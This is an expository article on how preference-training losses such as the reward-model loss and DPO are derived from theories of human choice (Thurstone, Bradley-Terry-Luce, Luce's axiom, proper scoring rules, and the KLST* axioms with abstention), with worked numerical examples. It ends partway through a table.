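# Deriving preference-learning losses from theories of human choice

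## Preference data, training losses and theories of choice

Preference training is the stage of building a language model in which developers adjust it to human judgements about its answers. They use preference data, which are records of a person choosing one answer to a prompt over one or more others. Developers turn these records into a loss, a formula that gives a lower number the better the model fits them. A computer then searches for a version of the model with a low loss.

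Choosing a loss formula for preference records requires an assumption about how people's choices depend on what they value. Psychologists and economists have built mathematical theories of this for about a century. Koyejo's Stanford lecture slides, *Human Preference Models*, begin the history with Thurstone's research on food preferences in the 1920s and continue with the economist McFadden, who used a choice model to forecast demand for the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system before it existed. The standard loss for preference training belongs to the same tradition. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies it as maximum-likelihood estimation of a binary logit model, which is widely used in econometrics. Researchers have since derived other losses from other theories of choice. The worth of each derivation depends on what it assumes about how people choose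 and on whether those assumptions hold.

### From a recorded choice to a trained model

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. Answer A suggests a polite acknowledgement with a reason and a new date. Answer B suggests saying "I was busy" and leaving the professor to deal with it. A labeler, someone the developers ask to compare answers, picks A. The record consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

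Koyejo's slides distinguish revealed preference, which economists infer from choices in ordinary life, from stated preference, which they collect under experimental conditions. The labeler's record is closer to stated preference, since the labeler does not have to send the email.

Suppose now that a hundred people compare the two answers and eighty pick A. The choice probability, the probability that a random member of this group chooses A over B, is then about 0.8. (In a dataset with one judgement per pair the 0.8 never appears, and the training has to infer it from similar pairs.) Choice theorists explain such figures with utilities. A utility is a number u attached to an option that represents choices; whether it also measures how much good the option does anyone is a further question. If people simply took the option with the higher utility, and all had the same utilities, the split would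 be a hundred to nothing. A link function F allows for the twenty who picked B. It is an increasing function that turns a difference in utility into a choice probability:

P(A over B) = F(u(A) − u(B))

The usual link is the logistic curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which gives the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model. In this model, a choice probability of 0.8 corresponds to a utility difference of ln 4, or about 1.39. The probability depends only on this difference, so adding ten to both utilities doesn't change it. As Zeng and colleagues point out, the data therefore don't determine a unique set of scores unless the score of one reference answer is fixed.

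Machine-learning researchers write "reward" where choice theorists write "utility". A reward model is a function r(x, y) that scores an answer y to a prompt x. Developers train it on preference data so that higher scores predict which answers people choose. The model learns human preferences as the labels show them, so if the hundred people are wrong about what professors will accept, an accurate reward model reproduces their mistake.

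The model that will answer users enters as a policy, π(y|x), a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A language model produces an answer piece by piece, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the pieces. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training, usually after an earlier round in which it learned to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then looks for the policy that maximises, on average over prompts,

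E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over answers y drawn from π. This is the RLHF objective. Its second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from π, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The positive number β sets the price of moving. Without the penalty the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. With it, the best policy has a closed form:

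π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It cancels in a comparison of two answers, so the new odds of A against B are the old odds multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). If the reference policy was equally likely to give either answer and the reward difference is 1.39, then with β = 1 the trained policy favours A by 4 to 1, the same split as among the hundred people. With β = 0.5 the odds are 16 to 1, and with β = 2 they are 2 to 1. In practice developers only approximate this optimum, because nobody can sum over all possible answers.

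The assumed theory of choice affects the trained model. Koyejo's slides mention the normal distribution's cumulative curve as an alternative to the logistic link. Under that alternative, a choice probability of 0.8 corresponds to a utility difference of 0.84 instead of 1.39, and with β = 1 and the same even reference policy, the trained model gives answer A about 70 per cent of the time instead of 80. A smaller β would correct this pair, but no single β corrects all pairs, because the logistic difference is 1.65 times the normal one at a choice probability of 0.8 and 1.79 times at 0.95. Theories can also disagree about what people respond to. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares two theories of how people judge short stretches of an agent's behaviour. The common theory is that they add up the rewards within each stretch, and the rival theory is that they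 judge how far each stretch departs from the best available decisions. In one pair, both stretches add up to −2, so the common theory predicts indifference while the rival predicts a preference. In the paper's experiments, the rival theory predicted real human judgements better, and training on it gave policies that matched human interests better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) calls the usual loss under-specified until a model of preference is chosen. Later stages of training do not average out a wrong assumption. Optimising the policy can favour the very answers that the fitted model overvalues, a point that *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) makes about errors in preference models generally.

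### Proper losses

A reward model with a link function is a forecaster: for each pair it yields a probability that the next person will choose A. A developer therefore wants a loss on which accurate forecasts do best. Write q for the forecast and let the true probability be 0.8. The log loss is −ln q if the person chooses A and −ln(1 − q) if the person chooses B. Its expected value at the accurate forecast is

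0.8 × (−ln 0.8) + 0.2 × (−ln 0.2) ≈ 0.500

and for a forecast of 0.6 it is

0.8 × (−ln 0.6) + 0.2 × (−ln 0.4) ≈ 0.592

so the timid forecast costs more. Overconfidence costs more too, and a forecast of 1 has an infinite expected loss, because one person in five will choose the option that it ruled out.

A loss is proper if, whatever the true probability, no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected loss. The log loss is strictly proper, and so is the squared loss, which is (1 − q)² if the person chooses A and q² if the person chooses B. The linear loss, which is 1 − q if the person chooses A and q if the person chooses B, is not proper. If the true probability of A is 0.8, its expected value is 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q, or 0.8 − 0.6q, which is lowest at q = 1 rather than at q = 0.8.

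| Forecast that A wins | Expected log loss | Expected squared loss | Expected linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.592 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 (true) | 0.500 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.545 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.20 | 0.20 |

*Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2019) derives the general result that under the linear loss, the best forecast is 1 whenever the true probability is at least one half, and 0 otherwise. This makes the loss unsuitable for a reward model with a logistic link. The logistic curve reaches 1 only at an infinite difference in reward, so training would push the scores of A and B apart without limit, even for a 51 to 49 split.

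Milder departures from properness are common in practice. A developer who cares more about one kind of error may give the corresponding records extra weight. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows that a log loss with unequal weights is no longer proper. If choices of A count double and the true probability of A is 0.8, the forecast that minimizes expected loss is 1.6/(1.6 + 0.2), or about 0.89. Anyone who knows the weights can in principle undo this distortion. But Gans argues that weighting can also change how finely a model learns to distinguish cases, and no later correction can restore a distinction the model never learned. Under stated conditions, he recommends learning accurate probabilities first and accounting for the relative severity of errors afterwards. He calls a strictly proper loss "preference-free", where "preference" refers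 to the forecast user's view of which errors are worse, not to the choices recorded in preference data.

The general theory of proper losses is usually named after the statistician Leonard Savage, for a 1971 paper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a rigorous version of his result, credit earlier work by McCarthy, and trace the basic idea back at least to Good in 1952. They treat scores as rewards, but with the sign reversed to give losses, the result for two outcomes is that any concave curve H on the interval from 0 to 1 defines a proper loss. For a forecast q of the probability that A wins, the loss is the height at 1 of the tangent to the curve at q if A wins, and the tangent's height at 0 if B wins. The expected loss is then the height of the tangent at the true probability p. A tangent to a concave curve never falls below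 the curve, so the expected loss is at least H(p), and the forecast q = p attains that minimum. The curve H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) produces the log loss, and H(q) = q(1 − q) produces the squared loss. Conversely, apart from irregular cases, every proper loss for two outcomes comes from such a curve.

There are thus infinitely many proper losses, and properness alone does not select one. If one of the candidate models is the true one, then under standard conditions minimising a strictly proper loss over more and more records leads to that model. But when no candidate has the right link function, minimising different proper losses can lead to different wrong models.

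### What "justified by a theory of choice" can mean

A developer who says that a theory of choice justifies a loss may be making any of three claims. The descriptive claim is that labelers choose A over B with the probabilities the theory gives. The normative claim is that the theory correctly describes how a rational person ought to choose. The statistical claim is that the loss is proper, meaning that accurate estimates have the lowest expected loss. Experiments on people's choices bear on the descriptive claim, arguments about rationality bear on the normative claim, and a proof settles the statistical claim.

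A theory can accurately describe choices that no theory of rationality would recommend. Suppose labelers respond only to length, and their choices follow the BTL model exactly, with utility equal to the number of words divided by a hundred. Nobody thinks that a student ought to choose advice by its word count. Even without such a bias, choice models include noise to fit the data, and a person for whom A is better gains nothing from choosing B one time in five. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) presents expected utility as a theory of rational agents, who maximise, and random utility as an extension that adds noise. An accurate description also doesn't make a loss proper, since a developer could fit the BTL model to these same labelers with the linear loss and get forecasts of 0 and 1.

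The normative claim can hold where the descriptive one fails. In economics, the standard theory of rational choice under risk rests on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the theorem gives designers "license" to construct reward functions, and adds that RLHF puts several of the theorem's assumptions about preferences in doubt. One of the axioms is transitivity. A labeler might usually pick A over B, B over C and C over A, where C is a new answer that advises the student to ask for more time without giving a reason. A defender of the axioms can reply that the labeler is choosing badly, which preserves the theory as a standard but not as a description of this labeler. Under the logistic or the normal link, a choice probability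 above one half requires a higher utility, so the three choices would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

Properness depends on neither claim. If labelers ignored both answers, rolled a ten-sided die and picked A on any number up to eight, they would have no utilities to discover and no reasons for their choices, but the forecast for A with the lowest expected log loss would still be 0.8. The same mathematics applies to forecasts of rain. Properness does not guarantee honest reports from a person paid according to a proper scoring rule. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* argues that this requires first knowing everything that shapes the person's attitude to uncertainty. Programmers build a training algorithm to minimise average loss, but a person with a stake in the outcome may weigh the possible losses differently.

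Machine-learning papers often blur these distinctions by calling any theory with axioms "normative". *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example. It studies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference data without a separate reward model, and identifies the BTL model and Savage's theory of properness as its two "normative" foundations. The paper treats the two separately, and its main theorem allows a wide range of losses to be combined with any choice model in a large family. In the older usage of economics and philosophy, however, a normative theory is about how people ought to choose, and a descriptive theory is about how they do choose. The BTL model, as a formula for how often people pick each option, is descriptive in this sense. Having axioms does not make it normative, because an axiom can state a regularity in behaviour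 as well as a requirement of reason. In such a paper, "normative" therefore means that the loss is derived from first principles, which leaves open whether anyone ought to choose as those principles describe.

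## Random utility, the logistic loss and Direct Preference Optimization

There are two ways to derive the logistic link. One adds random noise to utilities, and the other starts from a condition on the odds between options. Both give the BTL model, but they make different assumptions about the people choosing.

### Noise added to utilities

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone proposed a way to measure qualities for which no instrument exists, such as the excellence of handwriting. He observed that a person who repeatedly compares the same two specimens does not always prefer the same one. He concluded that each specimen produces an impression that fluctuates around a most common value, and that the person picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment. This is a random utility model, in which random noise raises or lowers each option's utility and the person chooses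 the option with the highest total.

Thurstone took the fluctuations to be normal, and his law reads

u(A) − u(B) = z · √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

Here z is the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the share of choices for A (0.84 for 80 per cent). The two σs are the standard deviations of the impressions, and r is the correlation between them within a single judgement. In the simplest case, the standard deviations are equal and r is zero. A share of 80 per cent then puts A above B by 1.41 × 0.84, or 1.19 standard deviations of a single impression.

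The logistic version for pairs is named after Bradley and Terry. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) cites Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper on paired comparisons as its source. Each option has a positive strength v, and the probability of choosing A over B is v(A)/(v(A) + v(B)). Writing v as exp(u) turns this into σ(u(A) − u(B)).

A particular kind of noise produces this formula. Suppose that the noise on each option is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−e^(−t)). Write d for u(A) − u(B). The person chooses A if the noise on B is less than the noise on A plus d. If the noise on A is t, the probability of this is exp(−e^(−(t+d))). Averaging over t, with the Gumbel density e^(−t) · exp(−e^(−t)) as the weight, gives

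P(A over B) = ∫ e^(−t) · exp(−e^(−t)(1 + e^(−d))) dt

The substitution s = e^(−t) reduces this to the integral of exp(−s(1 + e^(−d))) for s from zero to infinity, so

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) = σ(d)

McFadden brought this model into the study of consumer choice, chiefly through *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper published in 1974. His later survey, *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976), reports that when the noise is independent and identically distributed, choices follow the general form of the BTL model if and only if the noise is Gumbel. (The survey calls this distribution Weibull, and others call it double exponential.) That result depends on choices among three or more options. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977) shows that for pairs alone, other noise distributions give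 the same choice probabilities. Since preference data consist mostly of pairs, even a perfect fit to the BTL model would not show that labelers' noise is Gumbel.

With normal noise, the difference between the two draws is also normal, and the link is the normal cumulative curve. Economists call this the probit model. When the noise has the same spread, the logistic and normal links are close, though they differ proportionally more in the tails. The difference between two Gumbel draws has a standard deviation of about 1.81. For a utility difference of 1, the logistic link gives a choice probability of 0.73, and a normal link with that standard deviation gives 0.71. For a utility difference of 5, people would choose the worse option about 67 times in 10,000 under the logistic link and about 29 times under the normal link.

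The logistic curve owes much of its success to being easy to compute. McFadden's survey says that with normal noise and more than four options, calculating the probabilities was too slow for the standard fitting methods of the time. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, also say the logistic approach is appealing because it is computationally simple, and they offer a workable model with correlated normal noise. The logistic curve's computational advantage is small for pairs, because computers evaluate the normal curve easily.

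The Gumbel derivation assumes that a labeler has a utility for each answer and that the noise on the two answers is independent and equally variable. Thurstone saw that the noise could violate both conditions. A judge in a generous mood may overrate both specimens, which makes the errors positively correlated, and a contrast between specimens can make the correlation negative. He also expected ambiguous specimens to produce more variable impressions. Suppose the noise is normal and A is better than B by 1. If both impressions have a standard deviation of 1, people choose A 76 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation for B is 3 instead, perhaps because B is a long proof that is hard to check, they choose A only 62 per cent of the time. A reward model fitted on the assumption of equal noise will give a smaller difference in quality in the second case, even though the true difference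 is the same.

### Luce's axiom

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce instead stated a condition on the choice probabilities themselves, without assuming anything about noise. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, give it in this form: the probability of choosing an option from a large menu equals the probability that the choice falls in a smaller part of the menu containing that option, times the probability of choosing the option when only that part is on offer. Luce also assumed positivity, meaning that each option in any pair has some chance of being chosen.

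His axiom is equivalent to the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. If people choose the polite reply to the professor over the blunt one by 4 to 1, they must still choose it four times as often as the blunt one when a third reply is added. Researchers have challenged this condition when some options are similar, and Wise and Hausman call it "quite unrealistic in many choice situations".

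The logistic formula follows in a few lines. Take any third option C, and let v(A) be the odds of A against C and v(B) the odds of B against C, each measured in a pair. By IIA, these odds stay the same when all three options are on offer. On that menu,

P(A)/P(B) = (P(A)/P(C)) / (P(B)/P(C)) = v(A)/v(B)

IIA also implies that these odds hold when A and B are the only options. The probability of choosing A over B is therefore v(A)/(v(A) + v(B)), which equals σ(u(A) − u(B)) with u = ln v. For example, if A beats C by 8 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, A must beat B by 4 to 1.

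The argument uses a menu of three options, although a typical preference dataset has no such menus. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* points out that Luce's characterisation needs data on every possible menu, and that Luce and Suppes gave a characterisation for pairs alone in 1965. Their condition, the product rule, requires that the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C equal the odds of A over C. If all choice probabilities are positive, the product rule captures everything the BTL model implies about pairs. A researcher can test it with repeated judgements on three answers.

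Luce's derivation assumes less about the mind than the Gumbel derivation, because a labeler could satisfy Luce's axiom without having utilities, adding noise or maximising anything. But the axiom strictly constrains behaviour, since the odds of choosing A over B and B over C determine the odds of choosing A over C.

### The reward-model loss

Write y_w for the chosen answer in a record and y_l for the rejected one. Under the BTL model, a reward function r gives this record the probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). If the records are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. The method of maximum likelihood selects the reward function that makes this product largest. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign and averaging gives the reward-model loss:

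L(r) = −E[ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

where the expectation runs over the dataset. This is the log loss applied to the forecasts of the BTL model. Rafailov and colleagues describe the usual implementation: developers start from a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers, and add a layer that outputs a single number.

If a reward model scores A above B by 1, it predicts that a person will choose A with probability σ(1), or 0.731. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.731, or 0.313. If the person chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.269, or 1.313, which is higher by exactly the difference in reward.

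Training changes the scores in proportion to the slope of the loss. Each choice of A pushes the two scores apart with a force of 0.269, and each choice of B pushes them together with a force of 0.731. If people choose A 73.1 per cent of the time, the average push in each direction is 0.731 × 0.269, so the scores don't change. If they choose A more often, the gap grows. The reward model therefore settles at the score difference that reproduces the observed frequency, as expected with a proper loss.

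This arithmetic holds regardless of why people choose as they do. McFadden remarks that researchers can use, or misuse, the logistic model without reference to a theory of choice. But a developer needs the theory to justify treating the fitted scores as utilities.

### What comparisons cannot fix

Even unlimited preference data would not determine two features of the utilities. One is the zero point, which can differ from prompt to prompt because labelers compare only answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they give the same choice probabilities and the same optimal policy under the RLHF objective. The missing zero point therefore does no harm in training, but it matters when someone reads the scores directly. If an answer about the professor's email scores 5 and an answer to a chemistry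 question scores 3, that does not show that the first answered its prompt better or left its user better off.

Choices also don't determine the scale of utility separately from the scale of the noise, because doubling every utility and the noise leaves every choice unchanged. Thurstone therefore used one specimen's value as his origin and the spread of its impressions as his unit. The BTL model sets the unit by giving the noise a fixed spread, so noisier choices lead to smaller fitted utilities.

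Two groups of labelers could have the same utilities but work at different speeds. If the careful group chooses A by 4 to 1, the fitted difference is ln 4, or 1.39. If the hurried group has twice as much noise, it chooses A by 2 to 1, and the fitted difference is ln 2, or 0.69. A developer who sees only the choices cannot tell whether the hurried group cares less about the difference between the answers or judges it less reliably. Koyejo recommends normalising the scale before comparing utilities across datasets, usually by standardising the variance, but this cannot show how strongly anyone cares.

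The reward's scale affects the trained model because the optimal policy depends on the reward divided by β. Doubling the labelers' noise halves the fitted reward differences, which has the same effect on the policy as doubling β.

### Deriving DPO

Standard RLHF uses reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to find a policy that scores well on the reward model. DPO replaces both the reward model and the search with a single loss. Rafailov and colleagues begin their derivation with the RLHF objective for a single prompt, written as one expectation over answers drawn from π:

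E[r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

Write π*(y|x) for the closed-form policy π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), where the constant Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers. In terms of π*, the objective equals

−β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β ln Z(x)

The term with Z(x) does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy under the RLHF objective, which proves the closed form.

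In ordinary use, a developer knows r and wants π*. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

The reward of an answer is thus β times its log-ratio, which measures how much more likely the answer has become since the start of training, plus a normalising term. That term is the obstacle, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But it has the same value for every answer to a given prompt. In a comparison it cancels:

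r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β ln(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β ln(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

The remaining steps are to insert this difference into the reward-model loss and to put the policy under training, π_θ, in place of π*. The result is the DPO loss:

L(π_θ) = −E[ln σ(β ln(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β ln(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

Suppose that β = 1 and the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.2 each. During training, the policy moves to 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B. The log-ratios are ln 1.5 and ln 0.5, which differ by ln 3, and σ(ln 3) is 0.75. The policy therefore corresponds to a forecast that people will choose A over B three times in four. The loss is 0.288 if the labeler chose A and 1.386 if the labeler chose B.

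The forecast depends on how far training has moved the probabilities, not on which answer is now more likely. If the reference policy had given A 0.1 and B 0.4, and training had moved them to 0.15 and 0.2, the log-ratios and the forecast would be the same, but the model would still produce B more often than A. The parameter β determines how much a given change in the log-ratios affects the forecast. With β = 0.1, one of the values that Rafailov and colleagues tried, a forecast of 0.75 requires the odds of A against B to rise by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

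Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the method can represent any preferences that the BTL model allows. Under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent reward functions contains one that equals β times a log-ratio for some policy. DPO sets the missing zero point by selecting the reward function in the class for which Z(x) is 1.

The steps of the derivation rest on different assumptions.

| Step | What supports it |
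|---|---|
| The best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β) | The Kullback-Leibler penalty |
| Reward equals β times a log-ratio plus β ln Z(x) | Algebra applied to the best policy |
| The term β ln Z(x) cancels | Choice probabilities depend only on the difference in reward between answers to one prompt |
| The difference enters a logistic curve | The BTL model |
| The loss is the negative logarithm of the forecast | Maximum likelihood, or the properness of the log loss |

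The derivation uses a theory of human choice only in its third and fourth lines, and the cancellation would work with any link function, not just the BTL model's logistic one. With a standard normal link, the log-ratios in the example would give a forecast of 0.86 instead of 0.75, and the rest of the derivation would not change. The log-ratio comes from the penalty. Zhou and colleagues write in their introduction that DPO links reward to policy "using the BTL model", but their summary of the derivation, like the original, takes the log-ratio from the RLHF objective and introduces the BTL model afterwards.

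One can also read the penalty as part of a theory of choice. Zeng and colleagues describe perturbed utility, a theory in which a decision maker maximises expected reward minus a term that depends on the choice probabilities. This term may represent limited capacity to process information, and if it is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, the resulting probabilities have the same form as the optimal policy. In language-model training, however, the penalty has an engineering purpose. Rafailov and colleagues justify it as a way to keep the policy close to the answers on which the reward model is accurate and to prevent it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers, without making a claim about how labelers choose.

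The DPO loss does not contain the penalty as a separate term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the use of the reference policy. The example shows how weak this implicit constraint can be when data are limited. Suppose the policy instead gave A a probability of 0.03 and B a probability of 0.01, with the other 0.96 going to answers that nobody had compared. The log-ratios of A and B would still differ by ln 3, so the loss on this record would not change. But if the uncompared answers kept their relative proportions, the divergence from the reference policy would rise from about 0.05 to 0.36, and their implied reward would exceed that of the answer the labeler chose. Preference data that connected every answer to the others would rule this out. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so the equivalence between DPO and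 the RLHF objective holds at an ideal optimum that training may not reach.

Good results with DPO are also weak evidence that the BTL model is true. In one of the original experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained a language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The preferred text in each pair was always the one that a sentiment classifier rated as more positive. These labels had no noise, so they did not follow the BTL model, which gives the worse option some chance of being chosen in every pair. At every level of divergence, DPO still achieved a higher reward than the other methods, including PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF.

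### Error or taste

In random utility theory, a person chooses rationally at any given moment, ranking the options consistently and taking the best. The ranking may differ a minute later, and the theory doesn't explain why. Whether people should choose this way depends on what the randomness represents.

On one reading, the noise is error, because labelers have stable utilities but sometimes misjudge them, as Thurstone's observers misjudged weights. Of the hundred people who compared the two replies to the professor, the twenty who picked the blunt one made a mistake. The choice probabilities then have no normative force, because nobody ought to make mistakes at a certain rate, but the utilities may have some, since they represent what people would choose if they judged accurately.

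On the other reading, the noise is variation in taste. McFadden points out that a single person who draws a new utility function on each occasion is formally equivalent to a population of people with different but fixed utility functions, each of whom chooses once. The population version agrees with the classical economic view of a rational consumer. Eighty people prefer the polite reply, twenty prefer the blunt one, and each person chooses the reply they prefer. The fitted difference of 1.39 then summarises the split in the group and need not describe anyone's utilities.

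This reading supports random utility in general, but not the BTL model in particular. Suppose that a third of labelers rank three answers in the order A, B, C, a third in the order B, C, A, and a third in the order C, A, B. Each labeler is consistent, yet two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. By the product rule, the odds of A over C should be 2 × 2, or 4 to 1, but they are 1 to 2. With equal numbers of records on each pair, the best-fitting BTL model gives all three answers the same utility and predicts an even split on every pair. Random utility allows this pattern because it permits noise that is correlated across options, which the Gumbel derivation excludes.

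Thurstone treated the normal curve as part of the definition of the scale for a single observer. For a group whose members each judge once, he called it an assumption, and a safe one as long as biases about particular features of what they judge do not divide the group. Labelers who disagree about bluntness may be divided in this way.

Error usually can't be separated from taste in ordinary preference data, because the same person seldom judges the same pair twice. Rafailov and colleagues collected judgements from several people on some pairs of summaries. When the summaries came from DPO and from PPO at its best setting, two people agreed 65 per cent of the time. When one of them came from PPO at a much worse setting, agreement rose to 87 per cent. Random utility predicts this rise whether people disagree through error or taste, since they should disagree less when one option is clearly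 better. Asking the same people again would help to distinguish the two, because someone with a stable taste for blunt replies will choose the blunt reply again, while someone who chose it by mistake probably will not.

In 1977 Luce offered a more ambitious defence of his axiom, calling it a "canon of probabilistic rationality". Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues make this precise by dropping the positivity condition. They prove that choices satisfy the axiom exactly when a person first makes a rational selection, narrowing the menu to the options that are best by some consistent preference, and then breaks ties among them at random, with odds that stay the same across menus.

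Their theorem gives little support to a developer who uses the BTL model, because the model assumes positivity, which means that every answer has some chance of being chosen over every other. On this account, no answer is ever eliminated, so the person counts them all as equally good, and the fitted utilities describe only how the person breaks ties. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest that these utilities may reflect information "irrelevant in the rational assessment of the alternatives", such as past experiences and mental associations. A developer can reject that interpretation and treat the utilities as judgements of quality with some error, but must then defend this view on other grounds.

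The DPO loss is the same whether the twenty people made a mistake or meant their choice, but the reading affects what a developer should do with the trained policy. If they made a mistake, there is a case for lowering β so that the model almost always gives the polite reply, since a policy that gives the blunt one a fifth of the time reproduces their error. If they meant it, lowering β removes the answer they wanted.

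## A general choice theory with abstention: the DPO Unchained theorem

The derivation of DPO combines a Kullback-Leibler penalty, a logistic link and the log loss. *Principled Foundations for Preference Optimization* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works out how far a developer can change each part and still have a derivation. Zhou and colleagues presented a revised version, *DPO Unchained*, at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They claim in the abstract that any loss meeting their conditions "can be embedded with any human choice model". If they are right, a developer can pick a loss without knowing how labelers choose.

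### The KLST* axioms

Like Luce, Zhou and colleagues start from conditions on choice probabilities instead of assuming noise. They want these conditions to allow for abstention, where a person declines to choose between two options. Suppose that of a hundred people who compare the two replies to the professor, 60 pick A, 25 pick B and 15 decline. The choice probabilities are 0.6 and 0.25, and the remaining 0.15 is the abstention rate. Economists usually model abstention as an outside option with its own utility, which people choose when nothing on offer is good enough. Zhou and colleagues instead treat it as a sign that the two replies are hard to compare.

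The original theory comes from Doignon and Falmagne's *Difference measurement and simple scalability with restricted solvability* (1974). Zhou and colleagues use the simplified version from a 1989 textbook by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, and name their own version KLST* after the four. They add lotteries, following the economist Mark Machina, and cite experimental tests of random choice by Davidson and Marschak (1958). KLST* has three parts.

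Expandability extends the choice probabilities from answers to lotteries. A lottery shows one answer with probability α and another with probability 1 − α, and the person chooses after the draw. Let C be the reply that asks for more time without giving a reason, and suppose people choose A over B with probability 0.8 and C over B with probability 0.6. If a coin toss decides whether A or C appears next to B, expandability requires that people choose the lottery over B with probability 0.7, the average of the two.

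A local choice structure limits where abstention can occur. "Preferring" one option to another here means choosing it with probability at least one half. The structure has three conditions:

- Nobody abstains between two copies of the same option, a condition that Zhou and colleagues call bearability. People therefore pick each copy half the time.
- If people never abstain between A and B or between A and C, and they prefer A both times, then they never abstain between B and C. The same holds if they prefer the other answer to A both times.
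- If people prefer A to D, there is a chain of options from A to D in which they prefer each to the next and never abstain between neighbours. Labelers may balk at comparing a one-line reply with a full-page letter, but they can compare each with replies of intermediate length.

Monotonicity makes strengths of preference add up like distances along a line. Suppose people choose answer A over B at least as often as A′ over B′, and B over C at least as often as B′ over C′. Suppose also that they never abstain when comparing any two of A, B and C, or when comparing A′ with B′ or B′ with C′. Then they must choose A over C at least as often as A′ over C′, and they must not abstain when comparing A′ with C′.

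The textbook theory also needs an axiom called solvability. If C beats B 60 per cent of the time and A beats B 80 per cent of the time, solvability requires that for every percentage in between, some option beats B exactly that often. But there may be no reply to the professor that beats B exactly 75 per cent of the time. Lotteries between replies can replace the axiom. A lottery that shows A with probability 0.75 and C with probability 0.25 beats B with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75. Zhou and colleagues call this replacement the crux of their proof.

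From these axioms they derive a utility for each answer and a strictly increasing link F such that

P(A over B) = F(u(A) − u(B)), with F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1

In the BTL model the sum is always one, but here it may be less than one, and the difference is the rate of abstention. If F(1) is 0.6 and F(−1) is 0.25, then 15 per cent of people abstain from choosing between two answers whose utilities differ by 1.

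### What the axioms exclude

The axioms turn out to be much stricter than this conclusion suggests. Two short checks, neither of which is in the paper, show how.

Under the axioms as stated, nobody ever abstains, so F(z) + F(−z) always equals one. When people compare two copies of a lottery that shows A or B on the toss of a coin, expandability implies that half of the comparisons are between identical answers and half are between A and B. If anyone ever abstained between A and B, some people would abstain in the second half of these comparisons. Bearability forbids this because it covers every lottery. Since A and B could be any two answers, the argument rules out all abstention.

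The BTL model itself also has a problem. If A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0, people choose A over B, and B over C, with probability σ(1), or about 0.731. Let AB be a coin toss between A and B, and BC one between B and C. The averages are as follows.

| Comparison | Probability of choosing the first option |
|---|---|
| AB over B | 0.616 |
| B over BC | 0.616 |
| A over AB | 0.616 |
| AB over B | 0.616 |

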